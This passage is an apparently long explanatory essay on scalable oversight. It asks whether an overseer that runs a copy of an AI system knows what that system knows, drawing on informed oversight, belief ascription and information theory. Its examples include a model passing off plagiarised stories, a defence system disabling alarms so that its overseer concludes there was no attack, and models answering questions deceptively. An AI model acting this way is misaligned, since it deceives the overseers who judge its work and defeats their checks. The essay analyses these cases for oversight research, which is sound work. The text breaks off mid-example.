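# Does an overseer that runs a simulation of an AI system know what that system knows?

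## What is being asked when an overseer contains a copy of the system it oversees?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that deals with judging AI systems whose work is hard to judge. An overseer, which may be a person, a program or both, judges the quality of a system's output. During training, that judgment often serves as the reward, a number that the training process pushes the system to increase. If the system has knowledge that the overseer lacks, the overseer may give high rewards to bad work. One natural remedy is to give the overseer an exact copy of the system to run whenever it likes. Researchers in this field call running the copy simulating or emulating the system. Whether an overseer with a copy knows what the system knows is partly a practical question about neural networks and partly an old philosophical question about minds and their parts.

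Suppose an overseer asks a language model for an original short story, and the model submits one it copied from an obscure book in its training data. The overseer has never read the book and cannot search every book in print, but it does have a copy of the model. It runs the copy on the same request, with the same random seed (the number that fixes the model's otherwise random choices), and gets the same story, word for word. The overseer has confirmed that the model writes this story but has learned nothing about the copying, even though whatever process retrieved the text has now run again inside the overseer.

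### The tempting argument

It is easy to feel that the overseer must know about the book anyway, since everything the model has is now in there somewhere. Spelled out, with p standing for "this story comes from that book", the reasoning goes:

1. The system knows p.
2. The overseer runs all of the system, as a part of its own computation.
3. Whatever a part has, the whole has.
4. So the overseer knows p.

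Premise 1 is open to doubt because a network might reproduce a passage without having anything that amounts to the belief "this is from a book", much as a person can hum a tune they have heard and sincerely think they made it up. Deciding whether the network has that belief requires an ascription procedure, a way of assigning beliefs to a computation based on its answers, choices or internal workings, and two sensible procedures may give different results.

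Premise 2 is true by stipulation in the example, but "runs" can mean several things. The overseer might just start the copy and read the result. It might also stop the copy halfway, change one word of the request and compare the results, or ask the copy questions. How much the overseer learns depends heavily on which of these it does.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The premise is false as a general rule about parts and wholes, since every part of a bicycle can weigh less than two kilograms while the bicycle weighs twelve. It does hold for storage, because a computer with a file on its internal drive has the file. Whether it holds for an overseer's knowledge depends on whether the information is available to the overseer, meaning that the overseer can use it in its own answers and decisions within its limits of time and skill. The best-known dispute over this premise is about the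 philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man carries out a Chinese-speaking program by hand.

One could rescue the conclusion by using "the overseer" to mean the entire assembly, including the copy. Perhaps the assembly does know p. But the part that sets the reward still doesn't, so it gives full marks to a stolen story. For statement 4 to be useful in training, its proponents have to explain what, beyond the copy, would convey p to the part that judges. Experiments on trained models can test whether a proposed addition does this.

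### Five things an overseer might have

Much of the confusion comes from treating "full access to the system" as one kind of access when there are at least five. The stolen story looks different under each.

- The output: the text of the story and nothing else.
- A runnable copy. With this the overseer can produce the story again, and can also see what the system would write for requests that nobody has made yet.
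- The full trace of a run, meaning every intermediate value the copy computes on its way to the story. If the system drew on a memory of the book, the effects of that memory are somewhere in the trace. For a large network the trace is also an enormous heap of unlabelled numbers.
- The ability to question the copy. The overseer asks where the story came from and gets a reply in English, which may be false, since the training that rewarded the story may have rewarded reassuring replies as well. (One proposed way round this is to train a separate reporter that answers by reading the model's internal state.)
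- An account of what the internal states mean, good enough to translate some pattern in the trace into the claim "this paragraph comes from that book".

An overseer that runs a copy of the system can get the trace with little extra work, since it only has to record the run. It can also question the copy, if the system takes questions. But having a copy does not give the overseer the account. An overseer with a good account and one recorded run might catch the plagiarism without running the copy again.

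How hard it is to get the account depends on how the system is built. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the example of a system that is supposed to produce original art. If the system looks things up in an external memory, the overseer can check which pictures it looked at. If training has stored features of particular pictures in the system's weights (the numbers that hold what a network has learned), there is no lookup to inspect, and Christiano thought overseers would need new techniques. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he founded, is still looking for such techniques, even though its researchers can already run a model as often as they like. Its list of ingredients for a solution includes, marked as optional, a tool for determining whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons". If the ingredients work as hoped, ARC expects to be able, in principle,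 to describe the algorithms inside a model while it trains.

### Informed oversight

In 2016 Christiano posed the general problem of informed oversight, which requires that the overseer be able to work out everything the system knows about how good its proposed action is. This is less demanding than understanding the system completely. Christiano's example is linear regression, which fits a straight-line rule to data. The fitted rule probably knows nothing that its user doesn't, even though the user would have had a hard time working it out by hand.

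In the 2016 problem, oddly, the overseer is already smarter than the system. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online wiki on mathematics and AI alignment, describes a strong agent B overseeing a weak agent A. A produces an action y and B gives A a reward B(y), but B's actual objective is the true value U(y). This works if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that A cannot predict which way B's estimate will be wrong. As far as A can tell, raising the reward is then the same as raising the true value. If A can predict the errors, training will tend to find them.

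To put invented numbers on the story example, suppose a brilliant original story is worth 10, a modest original one is worth 6, and any copied story is worth −10. The overseer cannot tell copies from originals, so it assumes each story has a 1 per cent chance of being copied. It therefore scores the brilliant copied story at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 and the modest original one at 0.99 × 6 − 0.01 × 10 = 5.84. Training then favours copying, even though the system contained the information that the brilliant story was copied, which would have reversed the ranking.

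An overseer with far more computing power than a system may still be unable to evaluate the system's output. Arbital gives an example using a one-way function, which is easy to compute and, so far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. The system picks a string x, puts 111 in front of it, applies the function and submits the result. The overseer values only results produced this way. Even with a thousand times the system's computing power, it may be unable to tell a good submission from random noise, because such strings are easy to generate but hard to recognise. A similar problem arises with a Sudoku puzzle that has several solutions. The system solves the puzzle and submits part of its grid. The overseer can find solutions of its own, but most of them don't match the part it was shown, so it cannot tell whether that part belongs to any full solution.

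In the one-way case, an overseer with access to the run can record every step, and the record contains x. Arbital considers this remedy, with the reservation that the overseer must understand something about the system's mental architecture. That is trivial in the toy case, where anyone can see where x is stored, but in a neural network nobody has labelled the location. The copy gives the overseer a trace of the computation but not an account of what the trace means.

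A comment under the Arbital entry draws a distinction that makes the plagiarism case harder for the overseer. With the Sudoku grid and the one-way function, the system can justify a good answer by showing its work, and a reward can easily encourage it to do so. In other cases, a short proof can only show that an answer is bad. If the overseer wants cat pictures with no secret messages in them, for example, a short proof can show that a picture contains a message but not that it contains none. Plagiarism is the same kind of case, because the book and page number prove that a story is stolen, but nothing comparable proves that it is original. So the evidence the overseer needs would lower the system's own reward.

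Christiano restated the problem in 2019 with higher stakes. In his example, a system defends a computer network, and the overseer rewards it when there seems to have been no attack. The overseer can watch every bit that crosses the network and still miss an attack because it has almost no idea what the traffic does. Worse, a system that searches for actions that will lead the overseer to conclude "no attack" may find that disabling the alarms works.

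By then Christiano had also distinguished running a computation from knowing what it knows. *Towards formalizing universality*, his companion piece from 2019, allows the overseer to use the overseen computation as a "hint" and focuses mainly on overseers only slightly more powerful than what they oversee. He compares this with a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any other with only a modest slowdown. But he requires much more of the overseer than the ability to run the system. Its stated answers must epistemically dominate the system's beliefs, meaning that an observer who learned about both would still trust the overseer's answers.

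### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often questioned Christiano's proposals, did not see why this should be hard. In a public exchange about how to design rewards, he pointed out that Christiano's overseer sees everything the system sees and has more computing power. He asked why the overseer couldn't give a low mark to any action whose rationale it can't follow, or require the system to submit an explanation with the action and use that as a hint.

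Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that an overseer that gives low marks to all such actions ends up with a weaker system than a less careful developer would get. He thought it plausible that a good deal of intelligent human behaviour relies on regularities that are this hard to discover. He also doubted that "actions we understand" is a well-defined set, because any real action has some consequences the overseer foresees and many that it doesn't. He had two objections to the explanations. First, the overseer sometimes needs hints about why an action is bad, but under Dai's proposal the system gives only the rationale for its action. Second, a system can know something because of complicated regularities across its training data, and hints are then not enough to expose what it knows.

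Dai suggested that the overseer could approve an action that visibly works without knowing why it works. Christiano thought this brought back the original problem, since the system may know why an action that looked successful wasn't. The stolen story would easily pass this test if its readers hadn't come across the book either. Dai also asked whether the overseer could imagine that it had thought of the action itself, and then ask how far it would approve. Christiano answered that someone who devises a sophisticated action normally understands why it works, barring luck or a very powerful blind search. Re-running the copy gives the overseer the action without the understanding that usually comes from devising it.

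Dai's best guess was that the asymmetry came from memory. The system has absorbed its entire training history, while the overseer comes to each action fresh, so perhaps the overseer should have the training data too. Christiano agreed that this is a reason to think informed oversight is not obviously impossible, but he saw no guarantee that the data would be enough. Gradient descent, which improves a network through many small adjustments to its weights, leaves abilities in those weights that nobody wrote down, and the overseer's explicit procedure would have to recover all of them from the same data. With the training data, a plain text search would catch the word-for-word copy, but not a story that keeps the book's plot and scenes and rewrites every sentence.

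Dai seems to be right that the overseer need not lack inputs or computing power. When another participant offered lobbyists and spies as real-life analogies, Dai noted that both have information their targets lack. The participant conceded that the analogies were imperfect, and said the worry came mostly from having no good explanation of why things would turn out well. This falls well short of proving that the overseer cannot know what the system knows, but it is enough to reject the idea that the overseer knows it automatically.

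### Overseers made of copies

An overseer can contain the system it judges in iterated amplification, a training scheme for which Christiano needed informed oversight. The scheme alternates two steps. In the amplification step, as *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* explains it, an overseer works through a problem with the help of several machine-learned assistants. In the distillation step, developers train a new, faster model on what that team produces, and this model supplies the assistants for the next round. The team that judges a model can therefore include copies of that model. One participant in the exchange with Dai remarked that such an overseer should know everything the model knows. This could mean that the overseer is required to know it, which is informed oversight, or that we can expect the overseer to know it because of how it is built, which is the tempting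 argument again.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised limit of amplification with a human overseer. A person answers a question with the help of other people, each of whom can consult others in the same way, forming a tree. Nobody could staff it, but it gives a bound on what the scheme might achieve. Its versions differ in how much each person sees. In what *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* calls high-bandwidth oversight, a person has between 15 minutes and a day and can read as much of the input as time allows. In the low-bandwidth version, each person handles only inputs from a fixed finite set, as a protection against material that might corrupt their judgement, and passes anything longer to other copies without looking at it. Christiano speculated that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably unsafe, which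 corresponds to inputs of roughly 10 and 38 words of ordinary English. Such a tree might correctly answer a question about a novel that nobody in it has read. The whole tree would then have something that none of its people has, which is the reverse of the worry in the stolen story, where a part may have something the whole cannot use.

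## What does it mean to say that a computation knows something?

The tempting argument started from the premise that the model knows where its story came from, but there is no agreed way to check this. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) acknowledges that no theory of belief is universally accepted. Most philosophers treat a belief as an attitude to the truth of some proposition, but they disagree about what it means to have that attitude. Representationalists look for an internal state that represents the proposition, while dispositionalists look at how the believer behaves.

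In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano listed several procedures for assigning beliefs to a program. He didn't try to settle what it means for a program to know something, but asked that a good overseer be able to cope with the beliefs assigned by all of these procedures. They are thought experiments, so it doesn't matter if nobody could carry them out on a real network.

### Four ways of assigning beliefs

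The simplest way to determine what a program knows is to ask it questions in some fixed encoding and treat its answers as its beliefs. Christiano uses this procedure for the overseer, since people will rely on the overseer's stated answers. He admits that it fails for a Spanish speaker questioned in English and for anyone who lies. Another version is to look for the beliefs about hidden facts that would explain the answers. For example, a witness who correctly describes the inside of a locked room has probably been in it, even if he denies it.

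In the chess procedure, we show a program a position, see which move it chooses, assume that it is trying to win, and work out what it must believe for the move to make sense. We might conclude that it expects black to win a certain line, or that it thinks a pawn is worth three tempi (a tempo is one move's worth of time). These conclusions depend on the goal we assume. If we assume instead that the program is trying to pass for a human player, we can infer from the same moves what it believes about humans. Christiano accepts both interpretations.

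To illustrate the counterfactual procedure, Christiano imagines a program that outputs 1 on the input 113,327, which is prime. We can say the program knows this if it would have output 0 had the number been composite. If it would only probably have output 0, it knows that the number is "probably prime". A program that tries no divisors above 100 is like this, because it also outputs 1 for 10,403, which is 101 × 103. But 113,327 could not have been composite, so Christiano isn't sure that anyone can make this test precise. The same kind of question about a thermostat makes sense, because the room could have been colder. Trying the program on other numbers gives good evidence, but it doesn't quite answer what the program would have done if 113,327 were composite.

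Finally, we can assign beliefs to a program as it behaves under a particular condition, or to one part of the program. If a system answers differently in Spanish and English, we can assign it a separate set of beliefs for each language. If one part of a program arranges data in memory efficiently, that part has beliefs about how the program will use the data, whatever the rest of the program is for.

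Each of these methods gives a different answer about the stolen story. If we ask the model whether it copied the story and it says no, then judging by its answers, it believes the story is original. If it had changed the characters' names, and if we assume it wants high marks, the sensible explanation would be that it expected readers to recognise the old names. By the counterfactual procedure, the model knows how the book ends, because its story would have ended differently if the book had. Oddly, it doesn't follow that the model knows the ending comes from a book. And some part of the network may track whether a passage is memorised, even if the part that answers questions doesn't use this information.

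### When the procedure does the work

Christiano doesn't choose between the procedures. He thinks they would assign different beliefs even to a human, and he doesn't claim there is a unique answer to what a person "really" believes. His overseer has to do better than the beliefs any "reasonable" procedure assigns. He defines "reasonable" mostly by example, but the main idea is that the procedure must not do the "hard work" itself.

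A program that prints "yes" to every question will print "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Taken at face value, this output means that the program believes a result that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. By the same reading, it also believes that the theorem is false. A cleverer procedure might word each question so that "yes" is the right answer, and the one-line program would then answer every question correctly. But whoever words the questions has to know the answers already, so the correct answers come from the wording rather than the program. Under the counterfactual procedure, the program doesn't count as knowing any of the answers, because it would have printed "yes" in any case.

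Quicksort is a better candidate for having a belief. It is a standard sorting method that picks one item, splits the others into those that belong before it and those that belong after it, and then does the same to each group. When a reader of Christiano's post asked for a simple, transparent algorithm that could meaningfully have a belief, another reader suggested that quicksort believes 5 is less than 6. This seems fair, since the program makes the comparison and its output depends on the result. We only have to translate "goes before" into "is less than", but even that translation can go wrong. If quicksort sorts numerals as text, it puts 10 before 9, and we have to say either that it believes 10 is less than 9 or that its belief was about alphabetical order all along.

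The first reader also asked whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition. Christiano was happy for a procedure to attribute those beliefs to the program, or to attribute beliefs about which operations will please God. Such arbitrary beliefs are harmless because they don't make the program harder for the overseer to match. A program is only hard to match when it does work that makes its beliefs accurate.

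Christiano's atom-by-atom simulation of a room containing two people, Alice and Bob, is a harder case. The program computes where the atoms go, and we might credit it with extensive beliefs about Alice and Bob, but somebody has to find the rule that translates facts about atoms into facts about people. Christiano assumes for the moment that a reasonable procedure does assign these beliefs, though he admits that "reasonable" gets fuzzy here. The overseer would then have to search for "bridging" hypotheses, which link low-level facts to high-level ones. Christiano hopes this search isn't much harder than finding the physics.

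If the translation is much harder, it starts to look like the hard work that the criterion forbids. Any attempt to interpret a neural network's trace runs into this problem. The criterion needs a limit on how much translating a procedure may do, and Christiano doesn't give one.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes an earlier version of the chess procedure. It distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We take the physical stance when we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics, the design stance when we assume that it works as designed, as most people do to predict when an alarm clock will ring, and the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent. In the intentional stance, we work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett's starting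 rule is to credit it with every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. For example, we might predict that a chess computer won't take your knight, because it knows that it would then lose its rook.

Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the full sense. He saw that this might count too many things as believers. For example, we can predict that the lectern in his lecture room won't move by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He disqualified the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and had tailored the beliefs to fit. This resembles Christiano's rule about hard work, since in both cases the person assigning the beliefs has supplied the answer.

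Dennett argued that beliefs are more than a convenience for observers who can't do the physics. He imagined Martians who could predict the movement of every particle on Wall Street, including a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares. If they never saw him as having beliefs, they would miss the fact that countless other finger movements and sounds would have placed the same order with the same effect. An overseer with a complete trace of a network, but no account of what the trace means, is in much the same position, and if Dennett is right, it would miss the same kind of fact about the network.

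Dennett also explained what makes a belief be about one thing rather than another. A simple thermostat has no concept of a boiler, and the same mechanism could control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its belief is about the boiler only because it is attached to the boiler. If we gave it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, it would suit fewer and fewer other settings, until in practice only one interpretation was left. Dennett borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who noted that the longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated decipherings both fit. By this reasoning, a copy of the simple thermostat sitting on a shelf has no belief about any boiler. The interpretation of a copy of a large language model is likely to depend much less on what the copy is connected to.

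McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) have since developed a more formal version in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, which attributes goals and beliefs to random processes with inputs and outputs. Views of this kind still have the problem of attributing beliefs too widely. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some versions of "pure interpretationism", on which anything that can be interpreted as having beliefs has them, might imply that thermometers have beliefs. A supplemented version requires the believer to meet background conditions as well.

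### Armstrong's objection

Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards as needed. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought this kind of assumption mattered more than people realised. In a comment on Christiano's post, he wrote that inferring beliefs from outputs seems to have the same problem as inferring preferences from outputs. He said that if an agent isn't perfectly rational, the observer has to specify the irrationality themselves, which he called "prescribing beliefs".

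The proof he had in mind is about preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, start with a policy π, a complete rule for what an agent does in each state. They explain it with a reward function R, which scores every action in every state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and all of its biases. An explanation fits if p(R) = π, and for any policy at all, these three fit:

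- The agent wants nothing. R is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs π whatever the reward.
- The agent wants exactly what it does. R is 1 for the action π takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the highest immediate reward.
- The agent hates everything it does. R is −1 for the action π takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the lowest immediate reward.

These explanations are hard to rule out as contrived, because they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes a thing. Each of the three explanations needs a program little longer than the one that describes π, and Armstrong and Mindermann expect a realistic account of human biases to need a longer one. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of similar length, with the signs of both the reward and the planner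 reversed. The simplicity results are only semi-formal, since they depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, which has no settled definition.

The proof is directly relevant to copies because it assumes that the observer knows the agent's whole policy and can predict everything the agent will do. An overseer that ran its copy on every possible input would know the same, so running the copy more times can't show which explanation is right.

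Armstrong said only that beliefs *seem* to have the same problem, but a chess program illustrates how they might. Suppose the program moves its queen out of danger. It may want to win and have noticed the threat, or it may want to lose and wrongly think that this move throws the game away. If we assume enough mistakes, the second explanation fits every game it plays. An overseer that can look inside the program has more evidence than the proof allows, since it might see the program considering lines in which it loses the queen. It would still have to decide which internal numbers are evaluations, and whether a high one means good or bad.

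Researchers who infer beliefs from behaviour now tend to state their assumptions. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) infers an agent's goal and beliefs from its path, assuming that the agent takes close to the shortest route to its goal. The paper acknowledges that this inference would fail if the agent's behaviour were strongly irrational or adversarial. The inferred beliefs can be checked because the simulator records the true ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how an agent will behave in new environments, assuming that a model of the world guides what it does.

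Attributing beliefs to language models is harder because it isn't clear what they want, if anything. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers are often unsure of both a model's goals and its beliefs, which leaves the attribution "very underdetermined". An overseer worried about deception also has the least reason to assume that the model isn't behaving adversarially.

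### No fact of the matter

When the reader with the adding program pressed him, Christiano replied that he was considering all the reasonable ways of assigning beliefs to a system, without assuming there is a fact about which beliefs it has. This greatly weakens Armstrong's objection. If two accounts of the chess program fit equally well, the overseer has to match both, so it doesn't need to choose between them. The perverse account shouldn't be hard to match, since most of the beliefs it assigns are mistaken.

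Dennett had held a more moderate view. He thought there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs someone has if, say, they are deceiving themselves, but that it is an objective matter when this happens. He also thought the possibility of radically different but equally good interpretations of a human being was negligible in practice.

If Christiano is right that there is no fact about what the system believes, nobody can test an overseer against a list of what the system knows. The test depends instead on which procedures count as reasonable, so the dispute about knowledge becomes a dispute about the word "reasonable". Suppose one procedure reads "this passage is memorised" off the network's internal state. An overseer that has never heard of the book the passage comes from fails if we call that procedure reasonable, but may pass if we say the procedure does too much of the work itself.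 Christiano says he has no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief, which is why his definition relies on epistemic dominance.

Christiano uses a generous standard for the overseen system, assigning it beliefs by any reasonable procedure, and a strict one for the overseer, assigning it beliefs by what it says when asked. This also creates a problem for the tempting argument, which starts with "knows" in the generous sense but needs to conclude with "knows" in the strict sense. We could apply the generous standard to both, since one of the generous procedures assigns beliefs to any part of a computation, but then we would be back to using "the overseer" to mean the whole assembly.

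Some people would rather avoid the word "belief". In 2021 a participant in a mentoring programme for alignment researchers rewrote Christiano's definition without it, arguing that Christiano used the word for several different things and that people ordinarily mean something else by it. The replacement was "action-shaping intelligible information", meaning facts that can be put into sentences and that help determine what a program does. To exclude irrelevant facts, the new definition counts only those that help cause the program's actions, but it doesn't supply the theory of causation that this needs, so it has much the same difficulty as the counterfactual about 113327. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests a broader category of "generalized propositional attitudes", partly to avoid debates about whether AI systems have minds. Changing the vocabulary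 may well avoid some pointless arguments, but an overseer still has to find out which internal state corresponds to which claim.

### Lookup tables

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, asked in *Nuances with ascription universality* what happens when a program doesn't do its own thinking while it runs. Suppose a system reasons about how to deceive its programmers, and we replace it with a table that lists its output for every input. The table gives the same deceptive answers without any reasoning. If we assign beliefs only by looking at internal reasoning, we find nothing hidden in the table and may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

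Hubinger worried that a training process can do the searching and leave only the results in the network. He thought this could realistically happen in the distillation step of a scheme like iterated amplification, though he didn't expect anyone to build an AI system as a giant table.

A table of primes can store one bit for every number up to a million, with 1 meaning prime. Its entry for 113327 is 1. Whether the table knows that 113327 is prime depends on how far back the counterfactual goes. If we hold the table fixed and suppose that the number is composite, the output is still 1, so the table doesn't know. If we apply the same supposition to the program that filled in the table, the entry would have been 0, so the table counts as knowing. Christiano's description of the procedure doesn't specify which counterfactual to use.

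He did tell Hubinger, though, that he thought an overseer could easily match the table and could ignore any malicious thinking that went into designing it. He said we should be interested in the training process that produced the table, which could be hard to match.

An exact copy of a network includes whatever training stored in it, but not the search that training carried out. Suppose that training tried thousands of borrowed plots and reinforced the ones whose sources graders failed to find. The network then writes one of those plots because training made it likely to. Nothing inside the network has to represent the fact that graders missed the source, so the overseer could record and understand every value in its copy and still not find this fact. Hubinger concluded that making a network's internals fully transparent may not be enough if the training process stays opaque. Wei Dai's suggestion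 of giving the overseer the training data wouldn't fully solve this, because the data wouldn't record which plots training tried or which ones graders let through.

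## Is information inside a process the same as information its container can use?

Suppose the fact the overseer needs is inside its copy. Some part of the network works out whether the story is memorised and stores the answer in one internal value, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Claude Shannon's information theory and the standard logic of knowledge both imply that an overseer with the copy already has this answer.

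### Why the overseer already knows, on two standard theories

Shannon measured information by the uncertainty it removes. The entropy H(Y) is roughly the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions it takes, on average, to find out Y, so a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains for someone who has seen X. The mutual information between X and Y is the difference:

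I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Let X be the copy's weights, the request and the random seed, and Y the internal value. With the seed fixed, the copy is a deterministic program, so X determines Y and the conditional entropy H(Y|X) is 0. Since the overseer has X, it has all the information about Y.

By Shannon's measure, an overseer that never runs its copy of the AI system has as much information as one that runs it all day. This follows from the data processing inequality, which states that applying any function t to data X cannot increase its information about Y: I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y). That makes it harder to credit the overseer with knowledge *because* it runs the copy.

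The logic of knowledge also implies that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) describes a version of this logic that starts with the set of all possible histories of the universe. An event E is the set of histories in which it happens. If the actual history is u, then K(u) is the set of histories the agent cannot rule out, and the agent knows E if all of K(u) lies inside E. If E implies another event E′, every history in E is also in E′, so K(u) lies inside E′ and the agent knows E′ too.

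Wolpert gives the example of an agent that hears the product of two huge primes from an honest source. The product has only one prime factorisation, so under the theory the agent knows both primes, whether or not it has a computer. Wolpert calls this absurd. By the same reasoning, under the theory an overseer that knew the copy's program and input would know every value in the run.

Both theories ignore the time it takes to work things out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that entropy describes how well an agent could do in a game that rewards correct guesses, and that the standard definition lets the agent use prediction schemes of any complexity. They imagine someone intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited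 computing power could decrypt them, but a general who has to move his troops tomorrow can't use that information unless he can decrypt the messages in time.

The theories are still good for other purposes. Xu and colleagues accept the data processing inequality as a limit on how much a communication channel can carry. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* treats logically omniscient knowledge as an ideal that is useful for writing specifications.

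Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, gives a better reason to say that the overseer knows. He explained to his 10-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b), and 9a is always divisible by 3. She already knew every step, so Schwarz thinks there is a sense in which she had known the result all along. He says the same about himself when he makes a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two. He knows how all the pieces can move, and his problem is "one of access, not ignorance". Someone could say this about the overseer too, but the overseer would then know about the book only in the sense in which Schwarz knows about the coming checkmate.

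### Flint's counterexamples

In the series of posts *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), the alignment researcher Alex Flint asks what it means, at the level of physics, for knowledge to accumulate in one region of a closed system. An obvious answer is that the region's mutual information with its surroundings increases.

Flint imagines a computer that scans the inside of a shipping container with a camera and records where an object is. If we repeat this with the object in different places, the computer's memory has high mutual information with the object's position, as it should. But light from the object also hits the computer's case and displaces a few electrons. The microscopic state of the case then has high mutual information with the object's position too, so the case also seems to know where the object is.

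One reader replied that the case also catches light from everything else, so an observer uncertain about all that light could learn little from the marks. Another expected the correlation to disappear under less precise measurement, but the computer's record to survive. These replies may be enough to disqualify the case.

They don't help with a computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor. It is clearly learning something, but its mutual information with itself was at the maximum from the start. The same is true of any system and a part of it. If C is the state of the copy and O is the state of the whole overseer, including the copy, then O settles C, so:

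I(O;C) = H(C) − H(C|O) = H(C)

This holds as soon as the overseer loads the copy, and it would still hold after ten years of research into how the copy works. We therefore can't use mutual information to determine whether the overseer has learned anything about its copy.

Another post in the series, *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, asks how an artifact inscribed with instructions for building advanced technology differs from an ordinary rock, or from a video camera that has been recording since the universe began. An overseer with a full trace is much like the camera, since almost anything might be in the recording but nobody knows which minute to watch.

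### Having a procedure that yields the answer

In 1994 Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi introduced algorithmic knowledge, under which an agent knows a fact only if it has a procedure that yields that fact. Their 1995 textbook with Ronald Fagin, *Reasoning about Knowledge*, also covers the idea. It suits the study of attackers, who often hold a message they can't read. In *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, each agent has a local state and a knowledge algorithm. To find out whether the agent knows a statement φ, we run the algorithm on φ and the local state. It returns "Yes", "No" or "?", where "?" means the algorithm lacks the resources to work out an answer.

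An agent *implicitly* knows φ if φ is true in every situation in which the agent would have the same local state, and *explicitly* knows φ if its algorithm returns "Yes" for φ. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* calls an algorithm sound if "Yes" guarantees that the agent implicitly knows φ and "No" guarantees that it doesn't.

Suppose an agent's local state contains 10,403, the composite number that a program wrongly labels prime if it tries no divisors above 100. The agent's algorithm for testing whether a number is composite has the same limit, but returns "?" when it finds no divisor. The agent implicitly knows that 10,403 is composite, because it is composite in every possible situation, but doesn't explicitly know it. If the algorithm can also try 101, it returns "Yes". The agent then has the same evidence as before but can do more computation.

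This removes logical omniscience. As *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* notes, an agent can explicitly know φ and that φ implies ψ without explicitly knowing ψ. An overseer whose local state includes the full trace implicitly knows every value in it. It explicitly knows that the story is memorised only if its algorithm can derive this from those values.

The framework doesn't restrict which algorithms an agent may have, though. An algorithm that returns "Yes" for Fermat's Last Theorem and "?" for everything else is sound, so an agent that uses it explicitly knows the theorem without having proved anything. This is Christiano's problem of the procedure that does the hard work itself. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* allows only algorithms that try to derive a statement from the agent's observations using fixed rules. If the algorithm is also efficient, the agent could feasibly work out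 whatever it explicitly knows.

The framework also takes as given which algorithm belongs to which agent. If the overseer's algorithm includes the step "run the copy and read value number 4,118", and that value means "memorised", the overseer explicitly knows that the story is memorised. The part that sets the reward doesn't know this if it has no such step. Whoever builds the overseer decides which parts know by including the step or leaving it out.

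In Wolpert's theory, knowing something requires being able to answer questions about it. A rock on the moon is warmer in sunlight, so under a suitable definition in the older logic, the rock would know whether it is in the sun. Wolpert's theory rules this out because nobody can ask a rock questions. His "inference device" has a setting, which represents the question, and a yes-or-no answer. The device infers a quantity if, for each possible value of the quantity, there is some setting at which the device answers yes exactly when the quantity has that value.

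Wolpert lets the agent include any apparatus it uses, such as a computer for making predictions, so the overseer can include its copy of the AI system. Philosophers who believe in an "extended mind" might call the copy part of the overseer's mind. But asking a question then includes programming the computer to answer it, so somebody has to know how to program the copy to answer "Is this story memorised?"

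### Counting the bits a reader can use

Xu and colleagues keep Shannon's approach but limit what the guesser can do. They start with a set V of prediction rules that a particular reader is able to use. Each rule f takes an input x, or no input at all (written ∅), and assigns a probability to every possible value of Y. If the true value turns out to be y, the rule pays a penalty of −log₂ of the probability it gave to y. A rule that gave y a probability of one half pays 1 bit, and a rule that was certain of y pays nothing. Then:

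- H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average penalty that any rule in V can achieve, or get arbitrarily close to, when it sees X.
- H_V(Y|∅) is the same thing without X.
- The usable information is I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

The only condition on V is that the reader can always ignore X. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

The two measures can differ greatly, even in a small example. Two fair coin flips are recorded as bits a and b, and Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Together the bits determine Y, so they contain 1 bit of Shannon information about it.

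Now give the bits to a logistic reader. This reader computes a score z = w₀ + w₁a + w₂b, with whatever weights it likes, and gives Y = 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A large positive score means that it is nearly sure of 1, a large negative score that it is nearly sure of 0, and a score of zero means fifty-fifty. The four equally likely cases are:

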